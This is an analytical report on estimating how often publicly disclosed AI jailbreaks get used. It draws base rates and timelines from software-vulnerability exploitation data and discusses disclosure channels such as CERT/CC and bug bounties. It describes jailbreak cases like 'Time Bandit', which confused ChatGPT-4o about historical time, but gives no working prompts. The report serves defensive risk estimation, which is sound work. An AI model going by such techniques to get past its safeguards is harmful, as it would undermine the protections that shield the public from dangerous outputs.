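# What software exploitation data suggests about how often disclosed AI jailbreaks are used

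## Vulnerabilities, jailbreaks and the frequency in question

A jailbreak is a technique that gets an AI model to produce output its safeguards are meant to block. Developers train their models to refuse some requests, such as help with a nerve agent or ransomware. Several also run classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and stop it when a request or answer looks harmful. People keep finding ways past both, and some of these become public. The developer then has practical reasons to ask how many people will use the technique, how quickly its use will spread, and how far use will fall after a fix. There is no long record of jailbreaks to consult, but software security has decades of records on its own flaws, and people who work on jailbreaks have begun to use them.

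Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post about the company's Claude Fable 5 model, distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which unblock one specific behaviour, from universal jailbreaks, which unblock a wide range of harmful ones. It also describes minor jailbreaks, which only unblock requests that are probably harmless but that the classifiers block out of caution. A jailbreak's breadth matters for how often it is used because a universal jailbreak has more potential users, such as both would-be fraudsters and would-be poisoners.

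### What a red team measures

Most published numbers about jailbreaks come from red teams, which are paid to attack a system so that its owner can learn its weaknesses. FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers, attacked four leading models under identical conditions. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that it found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks against the two weakest models and none against the two strongest. Breaking Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300 each. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance that a single attempt succeeds, which is 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon on requests about chemical weapons. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) counts the working jailbreaks that 0DIN, which runs a bug-bounty programme for AI models, had against successive Claude models: 130 for Opus 4.7, 91 for Opus 4.8 and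 11 for Fable 5.

All of these figures describe what happens when someone attempts a jailbreak. Red-teamers do so as part of their job, but anyone else has to hear of the technique, want something the model refuses to give, and find the jailbreak less trouble than alternatives such as using a model with weaker safeguards. A price of $300 gives some idea of who could afford to break a model, but the number of people who do so could be six or sixty thousand.

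### A software flaw, from discovery to attack

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could use. Since 1988, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has taken reports of vulnerabilities, coordinated fixes with vendors and then helped publish advisories. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, present this arrangement as the model for AI. A disclosed flaw normally gets a CVE (short for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), a public identifier that lets vendors, researchers and security companies be sure they are discussing the same flaw. Mell, Bojanova and Galhardo (2024), in *Measuring the Exploitation of Weaknesses in the Wild*, report that the CVE list had 226,000 entries in March 2024 and was growing by about 25,000 a year. Growth has since sped up, with 48,171 new CVEs in 2025 and 70,135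 forecast for 2026 by Jerry Gamblin of Cisco, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026).

This list supplies the denominator for estimating what share of disclosed flaws are exploited. Security companies run sensors that detect attacks, and public catalogues collect the CVEs with evidence of real exploitation. Dividing the number of attacked flaws by the number disclosed gives a small share.

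In a hypothetical case, a researcher finds a flaw in a file-transfer program and reports it to the vendor on 3 March. The vendor confirms the flaw and reserves a CVE number on 10 March but keeps the number private. On 2 May the vendor releases a patch, a change to the code that removes the flaw, and publishes the CVE with a short advisory. Somebody posts working exploit code on 9 May. On 20 May a security company's sensors detect an intruder using the flaw against a customer, and from then on the flaw counts as exploited in the wild.

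That attack came 18 days after disclosure, which makes it an n-day attack. It would have been a zero-day if the intruder had used the flaw in April, before anyone had published it. N-day attacks happen partly because attackers, like defenders, learn from disclosures. Anthropic notes in its draft framework for grading jailbreaks that an attacker can sometimes build an exploit from a public vulnerability report, or just from seeing the patch. Customers are then open to attack until they install the patch.

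The last date in the sequence is less certain than the others because it marks the first attack that somebody with a sensor recognised and reported. Earlier attacks may have gone unseen. Mell and colleagues point out that the data needed to measure exploitation directly are not public, even for software. They instead used published forecasts from EPSS, a statistical model trained on feeds from commercial monitoring companies (eight in March 2024). Those feeds come mainly from sensors that monitor network traffic, so they may miss attacks that show up only on the victim's own machine.

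### A jailbreak on the same path

People occasionally report jailbreaks through the same channels as software vulnerabilities. Dave Kuszmar found that he could get ChatGPT-4o to answer requests it should have refused by confusing it about historical time, a technique known as "Time Bandit". According to heise online's news report *ChatGPT*, he contacted OpenAI shortly after the discovery and was eventually referred to Bugcrowd, a platform for vulnerability reports. The official record, CERT/CC's *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025), dates the notice to OpenAI to 16 December 2024 and publication to 30 January 2025, 45 days later.

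CERT/CC's staff reproduced the jailbreak. ChatGPT removed their prompt for violating its usage policy but still answered it, several times in a row. Journalists at BleepingComputer also got the jailbreak to work. Neither case counts as adoption, which means use by people other than the finder and the testers. CERT/CC's only comment on adoption was that a motivated attacker could exploit the technique at scale, and it gave no example of anyone doing so.

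| Step | Invented software flaw | "Time Bandit" |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Known to the finder, who may publish the date | No date in CERT/CC's note |
| Report to the developer | 3 March | 16 December 2024 (the finder's own earlier contact has no date there) |
| Public identifier | CVE, public on 2 May | CERT/CC's own note number; no CVE |
| Disclosure | 2 May | 30 January 2025 |
| Working method in public | 9 May | No separate date |
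| Repair | 2 May | CERT/CC records that OpenAI "mitigated" it, without a date |
| First use by others | 20 May, as far as sensors can tell | No record |
| Number of users or victims | Partial, from sensors | No record |

An exploit for a software flaw is usually a program that somebody has to write, so days or months can pass between the advisory and a working attack. A jailbreak is mostly ordinary language, so a full enough description of it is already a working attack.

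The remaining blanks have institutional causes, and a second case suggests they are typical. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) covers one technique that worked on eight AI services and another that worked on seven. CERT/CC notified most of the vendors on 6 March 2025 and published on 25 April. It reports that various vendors altered their services, but six of the seven vendor entries have the status "Unknown" and no statement. The seventh vendor, DeepSeek, is listed as "Not Affected" by the first technique, although CERT/CC's description includes DeepSeek among the services on which it worked. This is because DeepSeek accepted in its reply that the technique was a jailbreak but denied that it was an architectural vulnerability. One can normally check whether a given version of a piece of software contains a flaw, but here CERT/CC and DeepSeek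 did not agree on what would count as being affected.

OpenAI's (2025) CVE policy excludes jailbreaks, and the company generally reserves no CVE for problems on its own servers, where ChatGPT runs. Minutes of the CVE Board record a draft playbook on when AI flaws should get identifiers, and a working group's view that most problems arise in the applications built around models rather than in the models themselves. So there is no growing numbered list of jailbreaks like the CVE list. Private reporting channels don't provide a public record either. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe bounty programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic whose confidentiality agreements cover even repaired jailbreaks, and vulnerability programmes at Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI that exclude jailbreaks. They do credit Anthropic with a more open channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. They would like an independent clearinghouse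 to publish jailbreak frequency, severity and time-to-fix for each model. That would be a real improvement, but because a clearinghouse receives reports, its "frequency" would most likely be the number of jailbreaks found, not how often they are used.

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, released a draft jailbreak rating scheme for comment. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope* (2026) explains that the scheme rates severity and likelihood. Likelihood means how easily an attacker could find the technique and how easily they could use it, each scored from zero to three. A top score for ease of discovery means that anybody can look the technique up. Anthropic's own draft has two similar axes. These are sensible things to score, and they probably predict use to some degree,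 but nobody has yet checked the scores against counts of use because those counts are missing.

### Three quantities that people call "how often"

"How often will people use this jailbreak?" can mean at least three things, and the answers can differ by many orders of magnitude.

- *Probability of adoption*: the chance that anybody beyond the finder and the testers ever uses the technique, or uses it within some stated period.
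- *Reach*: the number of people or organisations it touches. One has to say whether these are users or victims, since a single user can send phishing mail to three hundred firms.
- *Share of conversations*: the fraction of all conversations with a model, over some period, in which the technique appears.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a service carries one billion conversations a month. Over a year, researchers disclose 20 jailbreaks against it, and outsiders adopt one of them. The probability that a disclosed jailbreak is adopted is therefore 1 in 20, or 5%. In the month after disclosure, 40 people use the adopted jailbreak in a total of 100 conversations, which is one in ten million of that month's conversations.

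Both numbers are correct, and a careless reader could use the first to raise an alarm and the second to dismiss it. They are also free to move separately. If 40,000 people had taken up the same jailbreak at the same rate, the share would have been one in ten thousand and the probability of adoption would still be 5%. In general, if *p* is the probability of adoption, *n* the number of users given adoption, *c* the conversations in which each of them uses the technique, and *T* the total number of conversations, then

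expected share = *p* × *n* × *c* / *T*

For a jailbreak disclosed this morning, whose fate is unknown, the invented figures give 0.05 × 40 × 2.5 / 1,000,000,000, or one conversation in 200 million. This formula doesn't include the red team's number, which is needed only to estimate how many of those conversations produced something harmful. Gray Swan's 5.7% is close to the invented 5% by coincidence. It is a success rate per attempt and doesn't help predict how many attempts there will be.

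The example also shows how easily adoption can go unnoticed. A random sample of a million conversations from that month would contain, on average, 0.1 uses of the adopted jailbreak. About nine in ten such samples would contain none, and a researcher who drew one of those might conclude that nobody uses it.

There is a further trap in the choice of unit, which Mell and colleagues ran into with software. They wanted the probability that attackers would exploit a whole type of coding error in the next 30 days, where each type covers many individual CVEs. If the CVEs have separate probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the chance that attackers use at least one of them is

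1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃)…

The chance that at least one item in a group is exploited grows quickly with the number of items. Cross-site scripting, a common type of web flaw with 25,177 CVEs, had a probability of 1.00 throughout the three-year study, while an obscure error type with three CVEs averaged 0.02. Yet about 95% of individual CVEs had a forecast below 0.1. By the same arithmetic, if each of 100 related jailbreaks has a 5% chance of adoption, the chance that at least one is adopted is 99.4%. This assumes the chances are independent, which they surely aren't for close variants, so the true figure would be lower. The reports that Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite of jailbreaking by members of Boko Haram and by Russian cybercriminals are therefore good evidence that people use jailbreaks, but they provide very little evidence about how likely the next disclosed jailbreak is to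 be used.

### Whether the comparison is fair

Software vulnerabilities and AI jailbreaks are comparable in that someone finds a weakness, tells the developer and publishes it, and attackers then may or may not use it. Only software has enough completed cases to show how often they do. However, a jailbreak has no fixed identity, needs little or no code, and may still work in a reworded form after the developer fixes it, which counts against the comparison. Anthropic accordingly concedes in a footnote that software flaws are in general "more straightforwardly discovered and patched than LLM jailbreaks".

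Anthropic's remark in the footnote concerns finding and fixing flaws, so it bears most directly on using software data to predict how fast use of a jailbreak will fall after a fix. Google has argued that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who are outside researchers, dispute this because some methods let a defender block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. The software comparison still holds for whether attackers adopt a published technique in the first place, because that depends more on what they want and what other options they have.

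## Choosing a base rate from software

Published estimates of the share of disclosed software flaws that attackers go on to use range from 0.23% to 15%, a factor of about 65. Any of them could serve as a base rate, meaning the assumed chance that a flaw will be used before anything specific is known about it. The estimates differ so much mainly because their publishers looked at different sets of flaws and counted different things as use.

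The lowest estimate comes from Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks attackers. Its *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) covers disclosures up to August 2026. Google saw attackers use about one in 431 of the flaws disclosed in 2026, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). The highest estimate comes from a 2014 study by a group that included Tudor Dumitraș of the University of Maryland, who summarises it in *Exploited Vulnerabilities and Exercised Attack Surfaces*.

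*State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) uses the known-exploited list (KEV) of the security firm VulnCheck, where Garrity works. The list is a public catalogue of attacked CVEs, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a shorter one.

Most of the remaining figures come from three publications involving the Cyentia Institute, the data-science firm that developed the EPSS model: *Improving Vulnerability Remediation Through Better Exploit Prediction* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues), *Prioritization to Prediction* (Kenna Security and Cyentia Institute) and *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* (Cyentia Institute, 2024). All three used data from sensors belonging to the security company Fortinet, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Jacobs and colleagues also cite an older figure from Sabottke, Suciu and Dumitraș (2015).

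| Share | Source | Flaws in the denominator | What counted as exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.23% | Google, as Help Net Security reports | CVEs disclosed January to August 2026 | Exploitation that Google observed |
| 1.3% | Garrity | 1,061 flaws that researchers found with AI | A place on VulnCheck's list |
| 1.4% | Garrity | CVEs published in the first half of 2026 | 495 CVEs of any age with first evidence of attack in that half-year |
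| 1.4% | Sabottke and colleagues, as Jacobs and colleagues report | Published vulnerabilities (2015 study) | A Symantec attack signature, Microsoft products only |
| 1.8% | Kenna Security and Cyentia Institute | 94,077 CVEs, 1999 to 2017 | Detection by sensors or in malware |
| 3.7% | Kenna Security and Cyentia Institute | 59,695 CVEs, 2017 to 2020 | The same, with more sources |
| 5.5% | Jacobs and colleagues | 75,976 CVEs, 2009 to 2018 | 4,183 CVEs in attacks, including mere attempts |
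| 5.8% | Cyentia Institute | All 237,687 CVEs up to May 2024 | 13,807 CVEs with any recorded activity, ever |
| 15% | Dumitraș | Known flaws in selected products (2014 study) | Real attacks in the records of security software |

### Attempts, reports and old flaws

Most of the larger figures come from sensors, which can register an attack whether or not it works. Jacobs and colleagues say their data cover attacks that were "at least attempted". If an intruder runs an old exploit against a thousand patched machines, the flaw counts as exploited even though every attempt fails. The equivalent for a jailbreak would be to count everyone who tries a published prompt, including those who get a refusal, which would measure adoption reasonably well but harm poorly.

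Google's counts are narrower. In its report on zero-days in 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group says it combines its own research with public reporting it considers reliable, and that it may have missed some cases. An attack is counted only if an analyst, or someone who writes about it, notices it.

Google and VulnCheck looked at nearly the same set of flaws for 2025, and VulnCheck found over three times as many exploited. VulnCheck (2026) reports in a press release that it added 884 flaws to its list that year, and that 47.7% of them, or about 422, had 2025 identifiers. Google counted 127, which Greig (2026), in *Google*, describes as flaws both disclosed and exploited in the period. Dividing by the 48,171 CVEs published in 2025 gives roughly 0.9% for VulnCheck and 0.26% for Google.

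Dividing all 884 by the same number of CVEs would give 1.8%, but more than half of the 884 had identifiers from earlier years. VulnCheck's 1.4% for 2026 also includes older flaws. In its *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), 148 of the 495 newly exploited flaws had been public for more than a year. The 1.4% therefore means that attackers began exploiting about 14 flaws of any age for every 1,000 published, not that they have used 1.4% of this year's flaws.

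The number of flaws first exploited in a year, divided by the number disclosed that year, can differ from the share of that year's flaws that are ever exploited. If the number of disclosures stayed constant from year to year, the two figures would eventually match, because older flaws first exploited this year would make up for this year's flaws that will be exploited later. When disclosures are growing fast, the ratio is too low because its numerator includes flaws from earlier years, when fewer were disclosed, while its denominator is this year's larger total.

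Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of exploitation data, lists 57,883 published CVEs and 674 new catalogue entries for the first eight months of 2026, but deliberately gives no ratio between them. The reason given is that the CVE programme has let many more organisations issue identifiers, which increases the number of CVEs without any change in what attackers do. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) adds other causes, including backlogs that those organisations are now clearing and open-source projects that nobody had examined closely before. These are good reasons not to read a falling ratio as a loss of interest among attackers. They are weaker reasons to give up on a base rate, since any probability needs a denominator, but this denominator includes more and more flaws that would not have received a CVE in the past.

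### Short follow-up and missing sensors

Google's 0.23% is also limited by short follow-up. Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, so a large share of the flaws in its denominator were very new. If the rise was steady, the average flaw had been public for about three and a half months at the end of August. In the Cyentia Institute's data, the median first attack comes about four and a half months after publication. On that timing, Google's figure might roughly double to near 0.5% once the 2026 flaws have aged. It would still be the lowest of the figures for CVEs in general.

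Exploitation that no sensor picks up lowers every figure in the table. The Cyentia Institute compared its own records with CISA's list, which then had 1,117 flaws, and found activity for 705 of them (63%). The rest had been good enough for CISA but had left no trace with Cyentia's data partners. If the partners' sensors miss the same proportion of all exploited flaws, the true share is not 5.8% but

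5.8% / 0.63 = 9.2%

Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate how many fish are in a lake from two separate catches. The method works only if appearing in one catch doesn't change the chance of appearing in the other. Heavily used flaws are likely to appear on both lists, which would make the 9% estimate too low. But CISA's list may contain more of the quiet, targeted attacks that network sensors are bad at detecting, which would make the estimate too high. The estimate therefore suggests only that the undercount is substantial but probably not tenfold.

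VulnCheck's data are patchy in the same way. The firm puts real vulnerable machines, called canaries, online to watch attacks on them, and these detected exploitation of only 61 of the 495 flaws. CISA had listed just 12 of those 61. Seventy-nine sources were each the first to report exploitation of at least one flaw. Patchstack, a WordPress security company, was first most often, with 70 flaws. Garrity links the growth in exploited CVEs since 2024 to Patchstack and two similar firms, which began assigning CVEs to WordPress plugins on a large scale. The count rose at least partly because people had started to number and watch those flaws. This suggests that the first organisation to track jailbreaks properly will record a rise in use partly because it is counting use that nobody had counted before.

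Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute give a similar explanation of why the share of flaws they found to be exploited rose from 1.8% to 3.7%. The later study had more sources of detection. The earlier one went back to 1999, and attackers had used many of its flaws long before the study's sensors could have recorded that use. The third reason they give is that the number of CVEs increased after 2017. This explains why the share of flaws with published exploit code fell over the same period, but it would have lowered the exploited share too, so the improvement in detection must have more than offset it.

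The 1.4% from Sabottke and colleagues is also too low because Symantec's signatures captured only flaws in Microsoft products, according to Jacobs and colleagues. The figure therefore leaves out attacks on other products.

### Popular products

Dumitraș's 15% is an exploitation ratio, which he defines as the share of a product's disclosed flaws that attackers have used in real attacks. The products included Internet Explorer and Adobe Reader, which were then on a very large number of computers. None of the products had a ratio above 35%. These figures are high because attackers prefer widely used software, whereas the full CVE list also includes obscure programs that hardly anybody would bother to attack.

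This makes 15% irrelevant as a base rate for a randomly chosen CVE, but for jailbreaks of the best-known models it deserves more weight than its position at the edge of the table suggests. A leading chatbot is more like Internet Explorer than the average program on the CVE list, because there are only a few such services and a great many people use them. The study also found that the ratio fell noticeably after the release of Internet Explorer 7 and Adobe Reader 10, both of which added a sandbox, an enclosure that limits what malicious code can do. Dumitraș is careful about the cause, since several protections changed together, but the drop suggests that the ratio depends on how hard the product is to attack as well as how popular it is.

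These comparisons give a rough breakdown of the factor of 65. Short follow-up contributes a factor of about 2, the difference between Google's and VulnCheck's counts for the same year about 3.3, and the choice of popular products about 2.6 (15% against 5.8%). Together they multiply to about 17, which leaves a factor of nearly 4. Much of that probably comes from sensors that register failed attempts, along with differences in the periods covered. The split is approximate and the causes overlap, but no single cause explains the spread.

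Commercial interests are another reason for caution. VulnCheck sells data on exploited flaws, Kenna sold a system for deciding what to patch and commissioned the research that bears its name, and security vendors sponsored the Cyentia Institute's 2024 study. A company that helps customers choose which flaws to fix benefits from the claim that few flaws matter and that it is hard to tell which ones do. A company that sells attack detection has more reason to find many attacks. The published counts are probably honest, but these firms choose what to count and which ratio to put in the headline.

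### How far exploitation spreads

A flaw counts as exploited whether one intruder tried it once or attackers used it against much of the internet. Jay Jacobs, who created EPSS, writes in the Cyentia Institute's study that "exploited in the wild" is "a relatively meaningless label". The study used data from more than 100,000 organisations to measure how many saw activity against each exploited CVE.

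Half of the exploited CVEs appeared at no more than 0.02% of organisations, or one in 4,600. Only 9.1% appeared at more than 1% of organisations, and 4.5% at more than 10%. That 4.5% is about 620 widely used flaws among the 13,807 exploited CVEs, or about one in 380 of the 237,687 published CVEs.

With a distribution this uneven, the average and the typical case are far apart. The 4.5% of flaws that each reached at least a tenth of organisations contribute at least 0.45 percentage points to the average reach. Adding the flaws that reached between one and ten in a hundred gives

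0.045 × 10% + 0.046 × 1% ≈ 0.5%

Exploited flaws affect an average of at least 500 organisations in 100,000, more than twenty times the median of about 20. The average is the right number for an expected total, such as *n* in the earlier formula for the share of conversations, but the median is a better guide to what will happen after any one disclosure.

The software figures count targets rather than the people who used each exploit, and one person with an automated tool can attack thousands of targets. A jailbreak's reach would normally mean its number of users, so these figures can suggest how unevenly use will be spread across jailbreaks, but not how many people will use each one.

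### Flaws that machines found

Red teams find jailbreaks by looking for them, but some CVEs exist because a defender investigated an attack and discovered the flaw behind it. Of the 495 flaws that VulnCheck added in the first half of 2026, 116 had evidence of exploitation on or before the day the CVE appeared. Leaving out all 116 would lower the ratio from 1.4% to about 1.1%.

Flaws that researchers find with AI more closely resemble a red team's findings, because they come from a deliberate search that produces many of them. Garrity combined a list from the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative with his own record of CVEs credited to Anthropic, for a total of 1,061 flaws. Attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%. VulnCheck's canaries detected attacks on four of the 14.

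Fourteen is a small number, and chance alone could have made it 9 or 20. A standard way to express this is the Wilson interval. With *p* for the observed share, *n* for the number of flaws and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

which here gives 0.8% to 2.2%. The calculation treats the 1,061 flaws as independent draws and covers only sampling error. Attackers may yet take up more of these flaws, many of which are recent, and VulnCheck may have missed some use already.

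In one part of this record, the evidence that attackers ignore vulnerabilities found by AI is weaker than it first looks. Anthropic reported 23,019 findings from Project Glasswing, its programme for discovering vulnerabilities with AI. By Garrity's count, 126 of them have become published CVEs, and attackers have used one. That is 0.8% of the published CVEs, or 0.004% of all the findings.

The smaller of those shares is close to meaningless as a base rate. Almost all of the 23,019 findings remain unpublished, so attackers could not have learned of them from a CVE, and if someone did exploit one, VulnCheck would have no CVE to put on its list. The share for published flaws is the relevant one, but it is based on a single case and is too imprecise to be very informative. Its 95% interval runs from 0.1% to 4.4%, which includes most of the general figures in the table. Similarly, a base rate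 for disclosed flaws would apply only to those of 0DIN's 130 working jailbreaks against Opus 4.7 that become public.

Garrity concludes that people have overhyped AI-assisted discovery relative to the evidence so far, but Google's data give some reason to hesitate. Half of the flaws that Google identified as probably AI-discovered let an attacker run code on a machine remotely, compared with 26% of other flaws. Google rated 58% of the probably AI-discovered flaws as medium risk, compared with 28% of the rest. One would expect attackers to prefer flaws like these, and in one case they did. An AI agent called Hacktron found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, and within a week of disclosure Google had seen six groups of attackers use it.

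Google attributes the difference in severity largely to researchers pointing their AI agents at important infrastructure. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) reports that Google considers the exploitation of AI-found flaws an early indicator, not an established trend. Google also warns that public data omit many such flaws. CVE records have no standard tag for AI discovery, and cloud companies often fix flaws on their own servers without requesting a CVE. The same problem applies to hosted AI models, whose developers can change a safeguard without telling anyone. For now, the evidence is consistent with AI-found flaws being somewhat more attractive to attackers than others, but not with attackers having used a large share of them.

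### Whether attackers keep up with disclosure

A base rate from one year is useful in the next only if exploitation grows about as fast as disclosure. Recent data are mixed on whether it does. Google counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025, a rise of about two-thirds in the monthly rate. Rapid7 (2026), another security company, found that new flaws with high or critical severity scores doubled between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, to 8,539, while the number of newly exploited flaws held roughly steady at 40. VulnCheck's list showed 10% more exploited flaws and 45% more CVEs than in the previous six months.

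The rise in Google's count is too large to be ordinary chance if each flaw is exploited independently of the others. But Google cautions that a single campaign or a batch of disclosures from one vendor can easily move monthly counts this small, according to ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026). Although the count rose, the simplest reading is that the share of flaws exploited has hardly changed. From Google's figures, it works out at 0.26% for 2025 and 0.23% for 2026, and the 2026 flaws have had less time to attract attacks.

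VulnCheck's figures for early exploitation fit a different explanation, that attackers have time for only a certain number of new flaws and take the best ones, however many are published. In the first half of 2026, attackers used roughly 200 CVEs within 31 days of publication. Garrity's comparison figures are 196 for 2024 and 194 for 2025, although far fewer CVEs came out then. The Cyentia Institute, by contrast, found that the exploited share stayed near 6% for years while the number of CVEs grew by about 16% annually. It suspected that a recent apparent decline in the share was just a delay.

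If attackers adopt a fixed share of disclosed jailbreaks, a red team that publishes twice as many can expect twice as many to be adopted. If attackers' attention is the limit, additional jailbreaks mostly compete for the same attention, and multiplying a 1.3% base rate by a much larger number of disclosures will overestimate how many are used. Software disclosures have not grown as steeply as they did this year for long enough to show which is true. CISA had counted more than 67,000 new CVEs in 2026 by September, and Greig reports a projection of 96,000 for the full year, well above the forecast of 70,135 mentioned earlier.

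### Flaws with public exploit code

Since a jailbreak needs no separate exploit program, flaws with published exploit code are a better comparison for it than CVEs in general. Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute found such code for 6.5% of the CVEs from 2017 to 2020. Attackers used 3.7% of all the CVEs, and 1.3% had both public code and real attacks. It follows that attackers used

1.3 / 6.5 = 20%

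of the flaws with public code, and about 2.6% of the others. In the older data, from 1999 to 2017, the same calculation gives 5.4% and 0.8%. The levels differ a lot between the two periods, but in both of them public code goes with a share about seven or eight times as high. Among exploited flaws, those with public code also saw nearly 15 times as much activity, spread over six times as many organisations.

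Publishing the code surely doesn't cause all of this. People write exploits for flaws that look useful or that attackers are already using, so some of those flaws would have been attacked anyway. For the same reason, 20% is probably too high for a jailbreak that a red team publishes as a matter of routine, and more appropriate for one that other people have independently taken an interest in. If the finder only outlines a jailbreak and withholds the wording, the figures for CVEs without public code are a better match.

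### Which figure to use

The best base rate for the probability of adoption depends mostly on how the developer would learn that somebody had used the jailbreak. If it would hear only of serious cases that investigators write up within a few months, Google's 0.23% is the nearest equivalent. If any credible report from any source would count, the 1.3% for machine-found flaws is a better starting point (0.8% to 2.2% from sampling error alone). A developer that can search its own logs and recognise failed attempts is like a company with sensors, so it should start near 6%. It should go higher, towards the 15% for popular products or the 20% for flaws with public code, if the target is a leading model and the full working prompt is public.

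For the earlier example of 20 disclosed jailbreaks in a year, the expected number of adoptions is 0.05 at Google's rate, 0.26 at the machine-found rate, 1.2 at the sensor rate and 4 at the rate for public code. Much of that difference comes from what the developer can see, so an estimate needs to include the standard of evidence behind it.

The shares in the table can't be used to estimate reach, because each counts a flaw once however many times it was attacked. The relevant evidence is the Cyentia Institute's distribution across organisations, which supports assuming that most adopted jailbreaks reach very few users and a few account for nearly all the use. Estimating the number of users requires another source.

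The software figures can't be used to estimate the share of conversations that involve a disclosed jailbreak. All the percentages in the table are shares of flaws. Even the Cyentia Institute's 8.6 million daily observations of exploitation count only attacks, with no matching count of ordinary traffic. Attackers could use 6% of all flaws whether attacks made up a tenth of network traffic or a billionth. The remaining terms of the earlier formula can come only from the AI service's own records.

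## When exploitation starts, returns and fades

A base rate gives the chance that attackers will ever use a flaw. A developer deciding how fast to respond to a new jailbreak also needs to know when use is likely to begin and how long it will last. Published figures for the time from a software flaw's disclosure to the first attack range from a few days to several months, again largely because they cover different flaws.

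### From disclosure to first attack

Garrity measures the time from a CVE's publication to the earliest evidence of exploitation. The median was 80 days for flaws first exploited in the first half of 2026, down from 120 days in 2025. Other firms report a much faster start. Koechlin (2026), in *How to prioritise CVEs by real exploitation, beyond CVSS, EPSS and KEV*, writes that the most dangerous exploitation happens in the first hours and days after release. Koechlin is chief technology officer of CrowdSec, whose free software detects attacks on its users' servers. CrowdSec tracked 332 exploited CVEs from late 2024 to mid-2026, and attackers began exploiting 36% of them within a day of publication.

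Rapid7's figures for the third quarter of 2026 also point to a fast start, with an average of three days between disclosure and exploitation of high-severity flaws (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). Another Rapid7 report gave a median of 5.0 days from a flaw's publication to its addition to CISA's known-exploited list, down from 8.5 (Rapid7, 2026). Short intervals aren't new. *Network Defenders Have About a Week to Patch Flaw, Study Finds* (Lemos, 2014) described a Recorded Future study of 188 exploited flaws, in which attacks typically came 7.5 days after publication.

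| Source | Flaws counted | End point | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garrity | 495 flaws of any age, first exploited in the first half of 2026 | Earliest evidence of exploitation | Median 80 days; 23.4% on or before publication |
| CrowdSec | 332 exploited flaws that attackers can reach over the internet | First attack on its network | 36% within a day, 63% within a week, 85% within 30 days |
| Pogorelec, on Rapid7 | 43 newly exploited flaws of high or critical severity | Exploitation | Average 3 days; 71% within a week |
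| Rapid7 | Flaws on CISA's list | Date of listing | Median 5.0 days |
| Lemos, on Recorded Future | 188 exploited flaws | Attack | Typically 7.5 days |

The age of the flaws accounts for much of the gap between VulnCheck and CrowdSec. Without the 148 flaws that had been public for more than a year, VulnCheck's count falls to 347. Of those, 116 (33%) had evidence of exploitation by publication day, close to CrowdSec's 36%. After a month, however, attackers had exploited 55% of VulnCheck's younger flaws, compared with 85% of CrowdSec's.

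CrowdSec's choice of flaws probably explains most of what remains. Its software runs on servers exposed to the internet and relies on detection rules, many written for particular CVEs, so its data favour flaws that attackers can find by scanning and that somebody thought worth writing a rule for. CrowdSec also reports that, among the newly announced CVEs it tracks, the share exploited within 90 days rose from 8% in the last quarter of 2024 to 67% (42 CVEs) in the second quarter of 2026. Since attackers use only a few percent of all CVEs, much of that rise could come from CrowdSec getting better at picking which ones to track.

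Rapid7's 43 flaws are also relatively easy to exploit, since attackers could use 34 of them without logging in or tricking a user. Even so, the three-day average is surprisingly low. If it is an ordinary mean and no delay counts as negative, the 29% of cases that started after the first week took at most about ten days on average (3 / 0.29). VulnCheck's data includes cases too slow to fit that limit, so Rapid7 either excluded such cases or used a different kind of average, such as the median. Rapid7's 5.0-day figure instead ends on the day CISA lists the flaw. CISA needs evidence of exploitation before it lists a flaw, so those attacks must have begun even sooner.

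The fall in VulnCheck's median is weak evidence that attackers are speeding up, because the early part of the distribution hardly moved. VulnCheck's *2026 State of Exploitation* (2026) counted 884 newly exploited flaws in 2025, of which 336 (38%) were exploited within 31 days of publication. In the first half of 2026, the figure was 191 of 495 (39%). The share that had been public for over a year changed more, falling from 36% to 30%.

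Growth in disclosures can produce a fall like this by itself. Suppose attackers start using 1% of flaws in the month of publication and another 1% two years later. If the number of disclosures is constant, half of the newly exploited flaws will be two years old. If disclosures double over those two years, only a third will be, even though attackers haven't changed their behavior.

All of these intervals may also be too long, because they end when somebody notices an attack. CrowdSec's network recorded five IP addresses on Amazon's cloud service exploiting one flaw 42 days before the security company watchTowr published its findings about it.

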